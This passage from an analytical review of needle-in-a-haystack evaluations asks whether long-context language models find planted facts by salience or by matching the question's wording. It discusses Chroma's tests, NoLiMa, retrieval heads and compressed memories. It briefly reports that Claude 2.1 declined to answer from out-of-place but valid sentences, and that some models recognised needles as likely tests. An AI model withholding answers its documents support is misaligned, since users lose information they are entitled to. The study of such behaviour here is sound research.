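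Some models also miss oddities in very short texts. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes two small Qwen2.5 models that could count how often a word was repeated. When one word in a list of ten was an intruder, they still wrongly answered "ten" unless the intruder was sixth, seventh or ninth. Perhaps they registered the intruder and counted it anyway. The answer changed when there were two intruders of the same kind.

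Larger models sometimes comment on the needle in their answers. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), written by the model's developer, quotes an answer in which the model retrieved a planted "fact" about storing honey and added that someone might have inserted it as a test or joke. The model evidently detected that the sentence didn't fit, but it may have used the question to find the sentence and detected the mismatch only afterward.

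The main objection to the claim that models use salience is that in a needle test the model is told what to look for. Attention compares the question with every earlier token, and that comparison doesn't require the needle to be unusual. Question match could therefore explain a perfect score by itself, and the needle's oddness would be a side effect of how testers build haystacks.

Two results favour this explanation. *Forgetting Transformer* reports that ordinary transformers, within the text length they were trained on, were perfect when the needle contained the question and sometimes failed when it contained only the answer. The needle was out of place both times, so salience can't account for the difference. (The version with the question is also longer, which may have helped.)

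The other result comes from Tandon and colleagues, who compared an ordinary transformer with models that condense earlier text as they read, before they reach the question. On a passkey test with 128,000 tokens, the transformer found the key 99% of the time, and their own condensing method found it 6% of the time. That method kept full access only to the last 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, and apparently found the key only when it lay there. Being out of place did not get the key into the condensing model's memory. The transformer succeeded because it still had access to the whole text when it reached the question. However, these were small models trained to predict ordinary prose, and remembering a random number is of little use for that.

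The objection doesn't settle the question, because a searcher who knows the target can still find it by looking for whatever stands out, as Bacon and Egeth's participants seem to have done. Language models might do something similar.

Yang and colleagues hid invented biographies either among other biographies or among Graham's essays, then asked models for details from them. The best model they tested did better with the essays, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder. They conclude that models exploit the mismatch between the hidden text and its surroundings. But surrounding biographies both make the hidden ones stand out less and add competing answers, since they give the same kinds of facts about other people. Either effect could explain the gap.

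Real targets lack salience in an important class of searches, but not in all of them. An error message stands out in a log of routine entries, and a lawyer looking for an indemnity clause knows a word it probably contains. But a mistaken step in a proof neither stands out nor contains a known keyword, and someone hiding a payment will try to make it look like the others. Chroma points out that people who give an agent a large collection of documents rarely supply exact keywords.

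Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not strictly follow, because models that are good at finding odd sentences might also be good at finding ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues found that models' scores on their biography tests, where the target blends in, had a correlation of 0.853 with scores on HELMET, a collection of realistic long-text tasks, and 0.559 with scores on RULER, which consists largely of needle-style tests. Models that did well on needle-style tests therefore tended to do well on the biography tests too, but the link was fairly loose. The biography tests also cover reasoning, so the correlation with RULER does not measure search alone.

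### A crossed experiment

The dispute comes down mostly to whether models rely on salience when they also have a question. To find out, a tester would have to vary four things independently:

- whether the needle is odd or blends in
- whether it shares wording with the question
- whether the haystack contains competitors
- whether the model gets the question, or only an instruction to find the sentence that doesn't belong

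This gives 16 conditions, but four are duplicates because the needle can't share wording with a question when there is no question. That leaves 12. If the needle is odd, its competitors should be equally odd, such as recommendations for sandwiches in other cities. Otherwise a model could tell the needle from its competitors by salience.

A model might find the needle in four ways. It might choose the oddest sentence. It might choose the sentence that shares the most words with the question. It might choose the passage closest in meaning to the question without checking that the passage answers it, which works as long as there are no competing passages. Or it might search, comparing candidates with the question and rejecting those that don't fit. The table shows the different accuracies that these simple hypotheses predict.

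| Condition | Oddest sentence | Most shared words | Closest meaning | Real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test: odd needle, shared wording, no competitors | High | High | High | High |
| Same, but the needle blends in | Low | High | High | High |
| Same, but no shared wording | High | Low | High | High |
| Same, but with competitors that are as odd as the needle and share as many words with the question | Low | Low | Low | High |
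| Blending needle, no shared wording, competitors | Low | Low | Low | High |
| No question, odd needle, no competitors | High | Low | Low | Unclear |
| No question, blending needle, no competitors | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The first row is the standard test, and all the predictions there are the same. The prediction for real search is unclear in the sixth row because a model that is good at checking text against a question may or may not be good at checking it against its surroundings. In the last row nothing identifies the needle, so accuracy there measures how often a model guesses correctly.

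Models may well combine several methods, which is why the factors should be crossed instead of changed one at a time. Suppose salience and shared wording would each lead a model to the needle 90% of the time on their own, and the two work independently. With both available, the model succeeds 99% of the time. Removing either one lowers the success rate by only 9 points, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both would leave the model with no way to find the needle.

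The tester could also borrow Theeuwes's method and compare an irrelevant sentence that stands out with an equally irrelevant one that blends in. If the one that stands out interferes more, the model is sensitive to salience even when the prompt specifies what to look for. To detect interference too weak to cause an error, the tester could check the answer and also record the probability the model gives to the correct code, as Liu did. That probability can fall long before the answer changes, so it could serve the same purpose as response times in experiments with people.

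Nobody seems to have published the full design. Chroma came closest, testing 18 models with eight text lengths and 11 needle positions. It varied the competitors, how closely the needle matched the question, and how similar the needle was to the haystack. But it tested competitors only with needles that closely matched their questions, and it always supplied the question. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences, which doesn't fit the salience explanation well, because shuffling should have made a planted sentence less conspicuous.

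Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, ran a fully crossed experiment with 4,200 combinations of model, type of alteration, surrounding text and position. But they gave the model the original and altered documents together and asked how similar they were, so the model did not have to search a long text. In 19 of 21 pairings of model and alteration type, the change affected the model's judgement less when the surrounding text was on an unrelated subject. This suggests that an out-of-place sentence may be easy to notice yet have little effect on the model's judgement, so testers should measure the two separately.

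### Tests without a question

Ordinary needle tests lack a control condition with an odd needle and no question about its topic. If a model can't find the sandwich sentence when asked which sentence doesn't belong, salience is an unlikely explanation for its success on the San Francisco question. Salience is a possible explanation if the model can find it, though the model may still rely on the question when it has one.

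Tests of this sort exist, but mostly for other purposes. In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (2021), models decide whether a document contains an intruder, a sentence that has replaced one of the originals. The models, now very old, did well on the kind of document they were trained on and much worse on other kinds. The intruders were chosen to resemble the sentences they replaced, so the task is harder than finding a sentence about a sandwich in essays about start-ups. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) includes a task in which the model gives the position of an off-topic sentence, but the paragraphs have only five or six sentences. Neither test shows how well models detect one odd sentence in 100,000 tokens.

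The wording of the instruction also matters, because a model that notices something odd may not mention it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes experiments that altered the text in which models reason before answering. Without a warning, the models didn't comment on two of the types of change, and the researchers switched to warning them that changes were possible. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used haystacks with two needles that contradicted each other. Models usually gave one answer without mentioning the other, even after the researchers dropped an instruction to reply with only a name. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a model has missed something, and the control should explicitly ask the model to look for what doesn't belong.

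The largest test of this kind uses errors that blend in. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors into papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, each serious enough to undermine one of the paper's main claims. Filtering out trivial changes left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five leading models of the time were then asked to list the passages most likely to contain an error, without any hint about its subject. The best, GPT 5, included the right passage among its top three in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. Today's models would probably do better. But the errors are hard to recognise as well as hard to find, since a model could read the right sentence closely and still not see what is wrong with it. To separate the two difficulties, a tester could show the model the faulty passage and ask whether it contains an error. A missed error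 would count as a failure of search only if the model recognised it when shown the passage.

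## Needles that stand out from the text and needles that blend in

In March 2024, Anthropic gave a needle test to its new model Claude 3 Opus. The haystack was a set of documents about programming languages, start-ups and finding work you love. The needle was a claim that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese are the most delicious combination of pizza toppings. Opus quoted the needle, then added that it was out of place and that someone might have put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic who had never seen a language model do this, posted the reply online, and VentureBeat reproduced his post.

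As with the SAGE Celer model's comment on the honey needle, Opus may have used the question to find the sentence and only then detected that it didn't fit the surrounding text. According to Opus's response, the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings, which could explain its success just as well. VentureBeat adds that the model may have been trained on descriptions of needle tests and recognised the format.

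A copying task in Chroma's report gives better evidence that models detect oddities they weren't asked about. The model had to reproduce exactly a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. When the repeated word was "apple" and the different one was "apples", Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the discrepancy and asked whether to correct it. These comments typically began at about 2,500 words. But a different word is easiest to detect among identical ones, and an essay is much more varied.

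### When an odd sentence lowers the score

Kamradt's grid had shown that Claude 2.1, an earlier Anthropic model, did badly on needle tests. On Anthropic's own evaluation, it answered only 27% of questions correctly. In December 2023, Anthropic raised that to 98% by starting the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" (quoted in Willison 2023).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports Anthropic's explanation. To reduce inaccurate answers, the company had trained Claude 2.1 on complex examples of retrieval from real documents. This made the model reluctant to answer when a document gave little support for the answer, especially if the support was one sentence that didn't belong. In one example, Anthropic's researchers inserted a sentence declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text. Claude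 2.1 would not acknowledge the holiday when a user asked about it.

So most of the original failures were probably not failures to find the needle. But the added words may have helped both by making it harder for the model to decline and by making it look for a relevant sentence first. They also improved answers based on single sentences that did belong in the document, so the needle's oddness was only part of the problem.

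A correct answer requires the model both to find the needle and to use it:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{find})$$

Oddness could make a model more likely to find a needle but less likely to use it once found. In an invented example, a model finds 99% of odd needles but uses only 30% of those it finds, while it finds 80% of needles that blend in and uses 90% of those. It scores about 30% on the odd needles and 72% on the others. A tester who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that odd needles are harder to find.

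### Chroma's two haystacks

Chroma tested salience directly in July 2025 by pairing each of two sets of eight needles with each of two haystacks, Paul Graham's essays and research papers from the preprint site arXiv. One set answered a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The other answered a question about which reranker, a program that re-sorts search results, is preferred for scientific subjects. Each set was on a common theme of one haystack, so it blended in there and stood out in the other.

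The table gives Chroma's similarity scores for needles and haystacks. A lower number means that the needles stood out more.

| Haystack | Writing-advice needles | Reranker needles | Which needles models found more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's essays | 0.529 | 0.368 | Reranker needles, by a significant margin |
| Research papers | 0.394 | 0.654 | Almost no difference |

Models did better with needles that stood out in the essays, but standing out made almost no difference in the papers, even though the gap in similarity was larger there (0.26, against 0.16 in the essays). If embedding distance measured what helps a model find a needle, the advantage should have been larger in the papers.

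However, the reranker needles may have been easier to find. They matched their question slightly better, with scores from 0.521 to 0.829, against 0.445 to 0.775 for the writing-advice needles. Let $s$ be the gain from standing out and $d$ the gain from being easier, which the reranker needles have in both haystacks. In the essays, the reranker needles have both advantages and lead by $d + s$. In the papers, the writing-advice needles stand out but are harder, so they lead by $s - d$. If $s$ and $d$ are about equal, there is a clear gap in the essays and none in the papers, as Chroma found. The same pattern would appear if the two sets were equally easy and standing out helped only in the essays. We can't distinguish these explanations with only four combinations of needles and haystack.

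Needles that blend in may also be harder to find partly because the text around them contains more half-relevant passages. Graham writes a good deal about writing, so his essays contain more passages that are half-relevant to a question about writing advice than research papers do. Chroma examined the ten passages closest to each question and confirmed that none answered it, which rules out a second correct answer but not passages that partly resemble one.

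Chroma concedes that two topics are too few for a general conclusion. It called models 194,480 times, but more calls only make the results for these two questions more precise. With 20 topics, each with its own haystack, question and needles, a tester could place every set of needles in every haystack. The 20 matching and 380 mismatched combinations would be enough to estimate how easy each set and each haystack is, and whether matching them also matters. This design still would not separate salience from competition unless the tester also controlled the competitors.

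Yang and colleagues moved invented biographies from Graham's essays into a collection of other biographies, which also changed salience and competition together. But their results suggest a limit on how much salience matters in the simplest case. When a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had to retrieve one fact, the move lowered its performance by 7.9%. If extra competitors never help, salience can't account for more than that. In harder versions, where the model had to retrieve more, the losses were 28.3% and 88.9%, and salience could have had a large effect or none. Competition probably explains some of these losses, because in a separate test with the length held constant, the same model did worse as the density of competing facts increased.

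Yang and colleagues also found that some models retrieve numbers more easily than other facts. Three of the models they tested did best on birthdates, although every biography in the haystack might contain one. A date doesn't stand out among other dates, so something else must explain this result. An advantage for numbers may also have contributed to high scores on the passkey test, where the needle is a number.

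### Shuffled haystacks

A planted sentence can stand out because of its subject or because it interrupts the flow of the text. Shuffling the haystack's sentences leaves the subjects unchanged but removes the flow, so it should lower scores if models find needles by noticing interruptions.

The models Chroma tested did better on shuffled haystacks instead, and the pattern held across its combinations of needles and haystack. The most informative combinations are those in which the needle matched the haystack's theme. Its subject barely distinguishes it from the surrounding text there, so it could stand out mainly by interrupting the flow. Shuffling removed that interruption without lowering performance.

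Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Haystack*, obtained a similar result with facts that were already part of the document. They collected American court opinions that became public after 1 July 2024, so that the five models they tested could not have seen them in training. The models had to say whether the court had affirmed or reversed a decision, whether the opinion mentioned a certain author, and whether it cited a certain case. For half of the citations, the researchers used fakes, which they made by swapping digits in real ones. They then scrambled the opinions, either within short passages or throughout the whole document.

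| Model | Original order | Scrambled locally | Scrambled throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.5% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 55.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8% | 73.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 11 points with local scrambling, then rose to 12 points above its original level when the whole document was scrambled. Srikumar and colleagues call this a J-shaped curve. They propose that models follow a coherent text from sentence to sentence but look up the target directly when there is nothing to follow. Local scrambling would be the worst case because it disrupts the reading without triggering the switch to direct lookup. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not examine what happens inside the models. The samples were also small, with 62 opinions for each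 of the first two tasks and 100 for the third, and guessing would get about half of the answers right.

Srikumar and colleagues treat the fully scrambled opinion as equivalent to a needle test because the target has lost its context in both. But scrambling puts all of the opinion's text out of place, while only the needle is out of place in a needle test. The models therefore did best when the target was no more out of place than the text around it.

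These results count against the idea that models find needles because they interrupt the text. They are much weaker evidence about needles on an unrelated subject, since a remark about sandwiches is still odd among shuffled sentences about start-ups. Shuffling may also make needles easier to find in other ways, which could hide any difficulty caused by their no longer interrupting the text. Chroma's needles make sense alone, while many other sentences need their neighbours to explain a "this" or a "he", so the needles may stand out more after shuffling. Shuffling also breaks up passages that could distract the model from the needle.

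Another possibility, suggested by Claude 2.1's behavior, is that a model may notice and distrust a sentence that interrupts coherent text. Shuffling the text would then help by making the sentence less suspicious. Testers could check this by separating refusals from wrong answers. If distrust is the reason, most of the extra failures in coherent text should be refusals, and an opening like the one Anthropic gave Claude 2.1 should remove them.

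### Memories that compress the text

A model that compresses its input has to select what to keep before the question appears, so how much the needle stands out might matter more. The compressing model that Tandon and colleagues tested in December 2025 can attend directly only to the last 8,000 tokens. For older text it relies on changes to its weights, which it makes about every 1,000 tokens by training to predict the text it has just processed.

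If this model can find a randomly placed key only within those last 8,000 tokens, it should succeed in 50% of texts of 16,000 tokens, and the rate should halve with each doubling of the length. The passkey results fit this closely:

| Length of text in tokens | Expected from the last 8,000 tokens alone | Compressing model | Same window, no compressed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 50% |
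| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 7% |

The compressed memory therefore did not improve needle retrieval. It did help the model predict ordinary prose, where it slightly outperformed a transformer with access to the whole text. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression "leaves out seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string".

That explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because all three needle tasks hid an arbitrary number or code in unrelated text. A compressing model might just as easily lose a needle that fits the text, such as an invoice number in a business letter, because the number is almost useless for predicting the rest of the letter.

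An odd needle might survive compression better, since a surprising token produces a large prediction error and so a strong signal to learn from. Some memory designs use surprise to choose what to store. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) reports that one such design failed. The paper's first version had reported that storing the most surprising tokens raised needle accuracy by up to 23 percentage points, but the gain came from programming errors, chiefly an indexing mistake that let the model copy the answer from its own input. With the errors corrected, no version of the model retrieved a complete needle in 2,250 trials.

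Swamynathan also measured which needles the memory stored. It kept at most 1% of the tokens from needles a tenth of the way into the text, but 49% to 66% from needles halfway through the longer texts. Near the start, the model has not yet adapted to the text, so everything is surprising and the needle doesn't stand out. The models had only 15.8 million parameters and failed even when Swamynathan forced the needle into memory, so their failure to retrieve it is weak evidence about larger models. The effect of position may be more general, because it follows from measuring surprise against the preceding text.

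A compressed memory can retain needles that are unrelated to the surrounding text. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) reports one that reliably retrieved such needles from texts of up to 128,000 tokens, far longer than those in its training. Each text contained five needles, which paired a four-character key with a six-digit number and were about as irrelevant to the text as a needle can be. The question asked for the number paired with one key. The memory updated itself after reading the whole text, and in some tests the model read the text up to four times before answering. What a compressed memory loses therefore depends on its design and training, not only on whether a needle is relevant to the text.

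### Facts that fit the document

If models relied heavily on facts standing out, they should struggle with facts that fit the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, used Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels and stories totalling about 2 million tokens. They wrote new facts about its characters, so that models could not answer from memory, and inserted them as a paragraph at ten depths in texts of ten lengths. Each model answered 30 questions. Some were about stated facts, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text.

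On the questions about stated facts, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 99.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.4%. Both still scored 99% at their maximum lengths, which for Gemini was a million tokens. GPT-5 mini averaged 96.4% but scored 89% at its maximum of 272,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 78.7% but scored 68% at 175,000. At least some models can therefore score nearly perfectly even when the needle's subject is related to the surrounding text.

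The experiment can't show how much harder blending in makes retrieval, because it had no matching condition with facts that didn't fit the surrounding text. The inserted paragraph may also have been easier to spot than it seems, since it was longer than a one-sentence needle and could have differed in style from the haystack, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili had shortened by summarising.

In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten sentences through texts of the maximum length. GPT-5 mini retrieved all ten facts when most of them were near the beginning or end, and none when they were clustered around the middle. They calculate that such a difference would almost never arise by chance. But the model answered all the questions in a single reply, and they tried each arrangement only once with each prompt, so one bad reply could account for all ten failures.

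They also repeated their tests with an instruction not to make anything up and to say if the text didn't contain the answer. At its maximum length, GPT-5 mini's score on stated facts fell from 89% to 72%, because it more often claimed that facts in the text were missing. The other three models lost no more than two points. These facts suited the story, so the kind of reluctance that Anthropic found in Claude 2.1 can also affect needles that blend in. Across all lengths, the instruction also raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini avoided inventing an answer from 74.1% to 89.8%.

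*TimeStampEval* (2025) includes questions about facts that apparently came from a real transcript rather than being inserted for the test. GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini models occasionally failed on these questions. Most models correctly found a ranking for solar energy near the end of the text. They did worst on an amount of funding in the middle third, where the text also mentioned another figure, $9.4 billion, eight times. The funding amount differed from the solar ranking in both its position and its competition from other figures, so this one question can't show which difference caused the failures.

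## Needles that share words with the question

Some models can find needles that fit the surrounding text, so they must have a way of finding them that doesn't depend on the needles standing out. The simplest way is to match words in the needle with words in the question, and the standard needle test makes this easy.

### Matching and copying

A transformer could answer the San Francisco question largely by matching and copying. Suppose it begins its answer with words from the question, "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", which also appear in the needle. Each layer of the transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. Some of these, called induction heads, look for the last time the latest tokens appeared and attend to what came next. In the needle, the next word is "eat", so the head copies "eat" into the answer. The match is now one word longer, and the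 process repeats until the model has copied the whole recommendation.

Longer matches attract more attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured this in Mistral-7B, a small open model, on texts of 2,048 tokens. A token that followed a two-token match with the current text received more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match, and tokens that followed three-token matches received still more.

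Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified the heads that do the copying and named them retrieval heads. They ran about 600 needle tests on each model and recorded each head's attention as the model wrote its answer. They counted a head as copying a token if the model wrote that token while the head gave its largest share of attention to the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

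$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

averaged over all the tests. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9 on that test.

Few heads do much copying. In the models that Wu and colleagues examined, between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads lowered the scores much less.

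A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluent but wrong answers. It recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, as GPT-4 Turbo sometimes did in Machlab and Battle's tests. When only some of the heads were disabled, its answer included the sandwich but not Dolores Park. Wu and colleagues also found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input rather than the needle. This suggests that these open models, at least, invented answers because they failed to find the needle.

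Later work complicates the idea of a fixed set of heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 13 heads in Llama 3.1 8B were copying at any one step, but that 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at some point. Disabling up to 20 of the heads that were copying at each step reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the procedure removes whichever heads are attending to the right token. Still, other heads could have taken over, and some did start copying, but they didn't make up for the loss. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports similar failures in a model that reads both text and images, using random heads from the same layers as a control.

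Retrieval heads also matter outside needle tests. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads disabled. At 128,000 tokens, its score rose from 13.7 to 18.2 for ranking passages by relevance and from 3.1 to 5.3 for writing answers with citations. Its score on synthetic recall tasks had little room to improve and rose only from 95.1 to 95.4.

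The retrieval score shows that a head copies from the needle, but not how the head found it. The head may have matched the needle to the question by shared words or by meaning. To tell which, a tester has to write questions that avoid the needle's words.

### NoLiMa

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles such as "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The question is which character has been to Helsinki. The needle never mentions Helsinki, so a model can answer only by connecting the museum with the city. Other needles rely on common sense. In one, Yuki has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. Some questions require two steps. If Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, a model has to connect the opera house with Dresden, and Dresden with the state of Saxony.

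To compare their test, NoLiMa, with earlier ones, Modarressi and colleagues calculated what share of the question's words also appear in the needle. The share was 90.5% for Kamradt's test and 6.9% for NoLiMa. For pairs of adjacent words, it was 78.9% and 0.2%.

They built the haystacks from short, randomly chosen snippets of ten books, so that models could not rely on having memorised a book. They removed sentences containing words that closely resembled the question's keywords. They also had a language model flag passages that might answer a question, checked these by hand, and removed any that did. This left very little text, other than the needle, that a model could mistake for the answer. They ran 7,540 tests at each length, using 58 pairs of question and needle, five haystacks and 26 needle positions.

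Each model also got a base score for how well it answers the same questions in short texts. For each pair, Modarressi and colleagues took the highest of the model's average scores at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, then averaged these over all pairs. Choosing the best of three results raises the base score slightly. The table gives accuracy for the 12 models in the preprint, all in use by early 2025 and with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

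| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of base score kept at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7% | 60.1% | 38.0% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% | 62.7% | 43.2% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 52% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 92.4% | 62.2% | 43.6% | 47% |
| Command R+ | 90.9% | 39.5% | 7.4% | 8% |
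| Mistral Large 2 | 87.9% | 51.5% | 18.7% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 32.6% | 13.7% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.7% | 44.4% | 28.6% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 31.9% | 14.2% | 19% |

Ten of the 12 models lost more than half of their base score at 32,000 tokens, at most a quarter of the length they were supposed to handle. In the published version, which adds a thirteenth model, 11 of the 13 fell below half. Prompting models to reason step by step helped, as did using models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1, but scores still declined, especially beyond 16,000 tokens.

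The most useful result comes from a control that changed only the question, so that it shared words with the needle again. For the Kiasma needle, the question might be "Who lives next to the Kiasma museum?" The needle stood out exactly as much as before because it and the haystack were unchanged, and accuracy was high even in long texts. When irrelevant text contained the question's words instead, accuracy fell severely. Shared words therefore direct a model to a passage whether or not it contains the answer.

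### Heads that retrieve by meaning

Once a model has found the Kiasma needle, it can still copy "Yuki" from it. But according to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), a score based on strict copying may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested this with NoLiMa needles in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

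They measured how much each head raises the score of the correct answer. For a token at position $j$, the head's contribution is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u^\top W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the token's share of the head's attention, $v_j$ is the token's value, $W_O$ converts the head's output into the form that the rest of the model uses, and $u$ is the direction that raises the score of the correct answer. They added up the contributions from the needle and subtracted the average contribution from an equal length of other text. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but contributes almost nothing to the answer "Yuki", while another gives it only 8% but contributes a lot. A measure of attention alone would favour the first head.

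Gema and colleagues then disabled 50 heads at a time in Qwen3-8B and measured how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling the 50 heads that copied most in ordinary needle tests lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.292. Disabling instead the 50 that contributed most to the answer lowered it to zero. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training without this second set, so those heads seem to be specific to retrieval.

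Removing the heads identified by a simpler measure, which compared attention on the needle with attention elsewhere and ignored copying, reduced the score to 0.148. Heads that attend to the needle without copying the token they attend to therefore make up a good part of what the copying score misses. The results varied among the six models, and in one the simpler measure identified the more important heads. Still, the heads that explain success on an ordinary needle test do not fully explain success on NoLiMa, and a model could be strong in one kind of retrieval and weak in the other.

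### Later models on the same needles

The models tested in NoLiMa are now nearly two years old. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on some of NoLiMa's common-sense needles, in texts of up to a million characters (about 250,000 tokens). The one-step questions were about fish or milk, while the two-step questions named a dish or drink, such as brandade, which contains fish. The table shows how many of 16 questions each model answered correctly at two text lengths, the longer of which was 700,000 characters (about 175,000 tokens).

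| Model | One step, 10,000 characters | One step, 700,000 characters | Two steps, 10,000 characters | Two steps, 700,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 5 | 11 | 2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also answered every one-step question correctly at a million characters. Neither is its developer's newest model, so the weakness NoLiMa revealed isn't an inherent limit of language models. But some later models still had it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 16 one-step questions correctly in the shorter text but missed 7 in the longer one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no trouble with one-step questions at either length, but on two-step questions it fell from 16 correct answers in the shorter text to 5 in the longer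 one.

Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, did no worse on two-step questions in the long text than in the short one, so its errors on those questions probably come from the inference rather than the search. A tester who looked only at the long text might have blamed the errors on its length.

These results probably overstate the progress since NoLiMa. GPT-4o correctly answered 15 of 16 one-step questions and 14 of 16 two-step questions at 200,000 characters (about 50,000 tokens), but its accuracy on the full NoLiMa was 69.7% at only 32,000 tokens. The needles Banerjee and colleagues chose therefore seem easier than the full set. With so few questions per cell, a difference of one or two correct answers also means little.

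Banerjee and colleagues fixed some of the failures by also asking for the numbers of the lines that supported the answer. With this request, Gemini 3 Flash went from 11 to 16 correct two-step answers at 500,000 characters, and Sonnet 4.5 went from 9 to 12 correct one-step answers at 700,000, but GPT-4o did worse. The request may make a model search more thoroughly, as Anthropic's added sentence may have done for Claude 2.1.

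### Chroma's graded needles

Chroma objects that NoLiMa tests outside knowledge as well as retrieval. By its count, 72.4% of the question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, such as where the Kiasma museum is. A model that doesn't know this can't answer even if it finds the needle.

The base scores partly answer this objection. GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short texts, so it could recall nearly all the facts it needed, and missing knowledge can't explain why it scored 69.7% in longer ones. But a model that can recall a fact in a short text may still fail to use it when there are thousands of sentences to process. The loss would then come from searching and recalling the fact together, and NoLiMa cannot separate them. Banerjee and colleagues' one-step questions require much less specialised knowledge, and Sonnet 4.5 still did worse on them in longer texts.

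Chroma's own experiment avoids the problem by using needles that answer the question directly but vary in how closely they match it. Chroma ranked the eight needles in each of its two sets by similarity to the question, then tested every needle in texts of different lengths.

In short texts, models, especially the better ones, did well even with the needles least similar to the question. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar half of the needles than for the more similar half. Chroma attributes the decline to length, not to the difficulty of matching needle and question, because the same needles had worked in short texts. It found that the needle's position had no notable effect.

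The softmax formula for attention suggests why a weak match might cost little at first. Suppose a closely matching needle scores 12, a weakly matching one scores 9, and every other token scores 0. Their shares of attention would be:

| Other tokens | Close match | Weak match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 62% | 7% |

The gap between the scores is 3 throughout, but it matters much more in the longer texts. These numbers are invented, and a real model combines many heads, so the table shows only that a fixed difference in matching can produce the pattern, even if the needle isn't odd.

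Chroma's measure, embedding similarity, combines wording and meaning, so the experiment shows that the overall match matters but not how much of the effect comes from shared words. NoLiMa isolates shared words better but also requires the model to make inferences. An experiment could avoid both problems by paraphrasing a single question several times, changing only how many words it shares with the needle.

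### Known features and odd ones

A model that looks for the question's words is searching for a known feature, like a person who looks only at the purple digits because the target is purple. In Guided Search terms, shared words make the needle a closer match to what the searcher is looking for, but no more salient.

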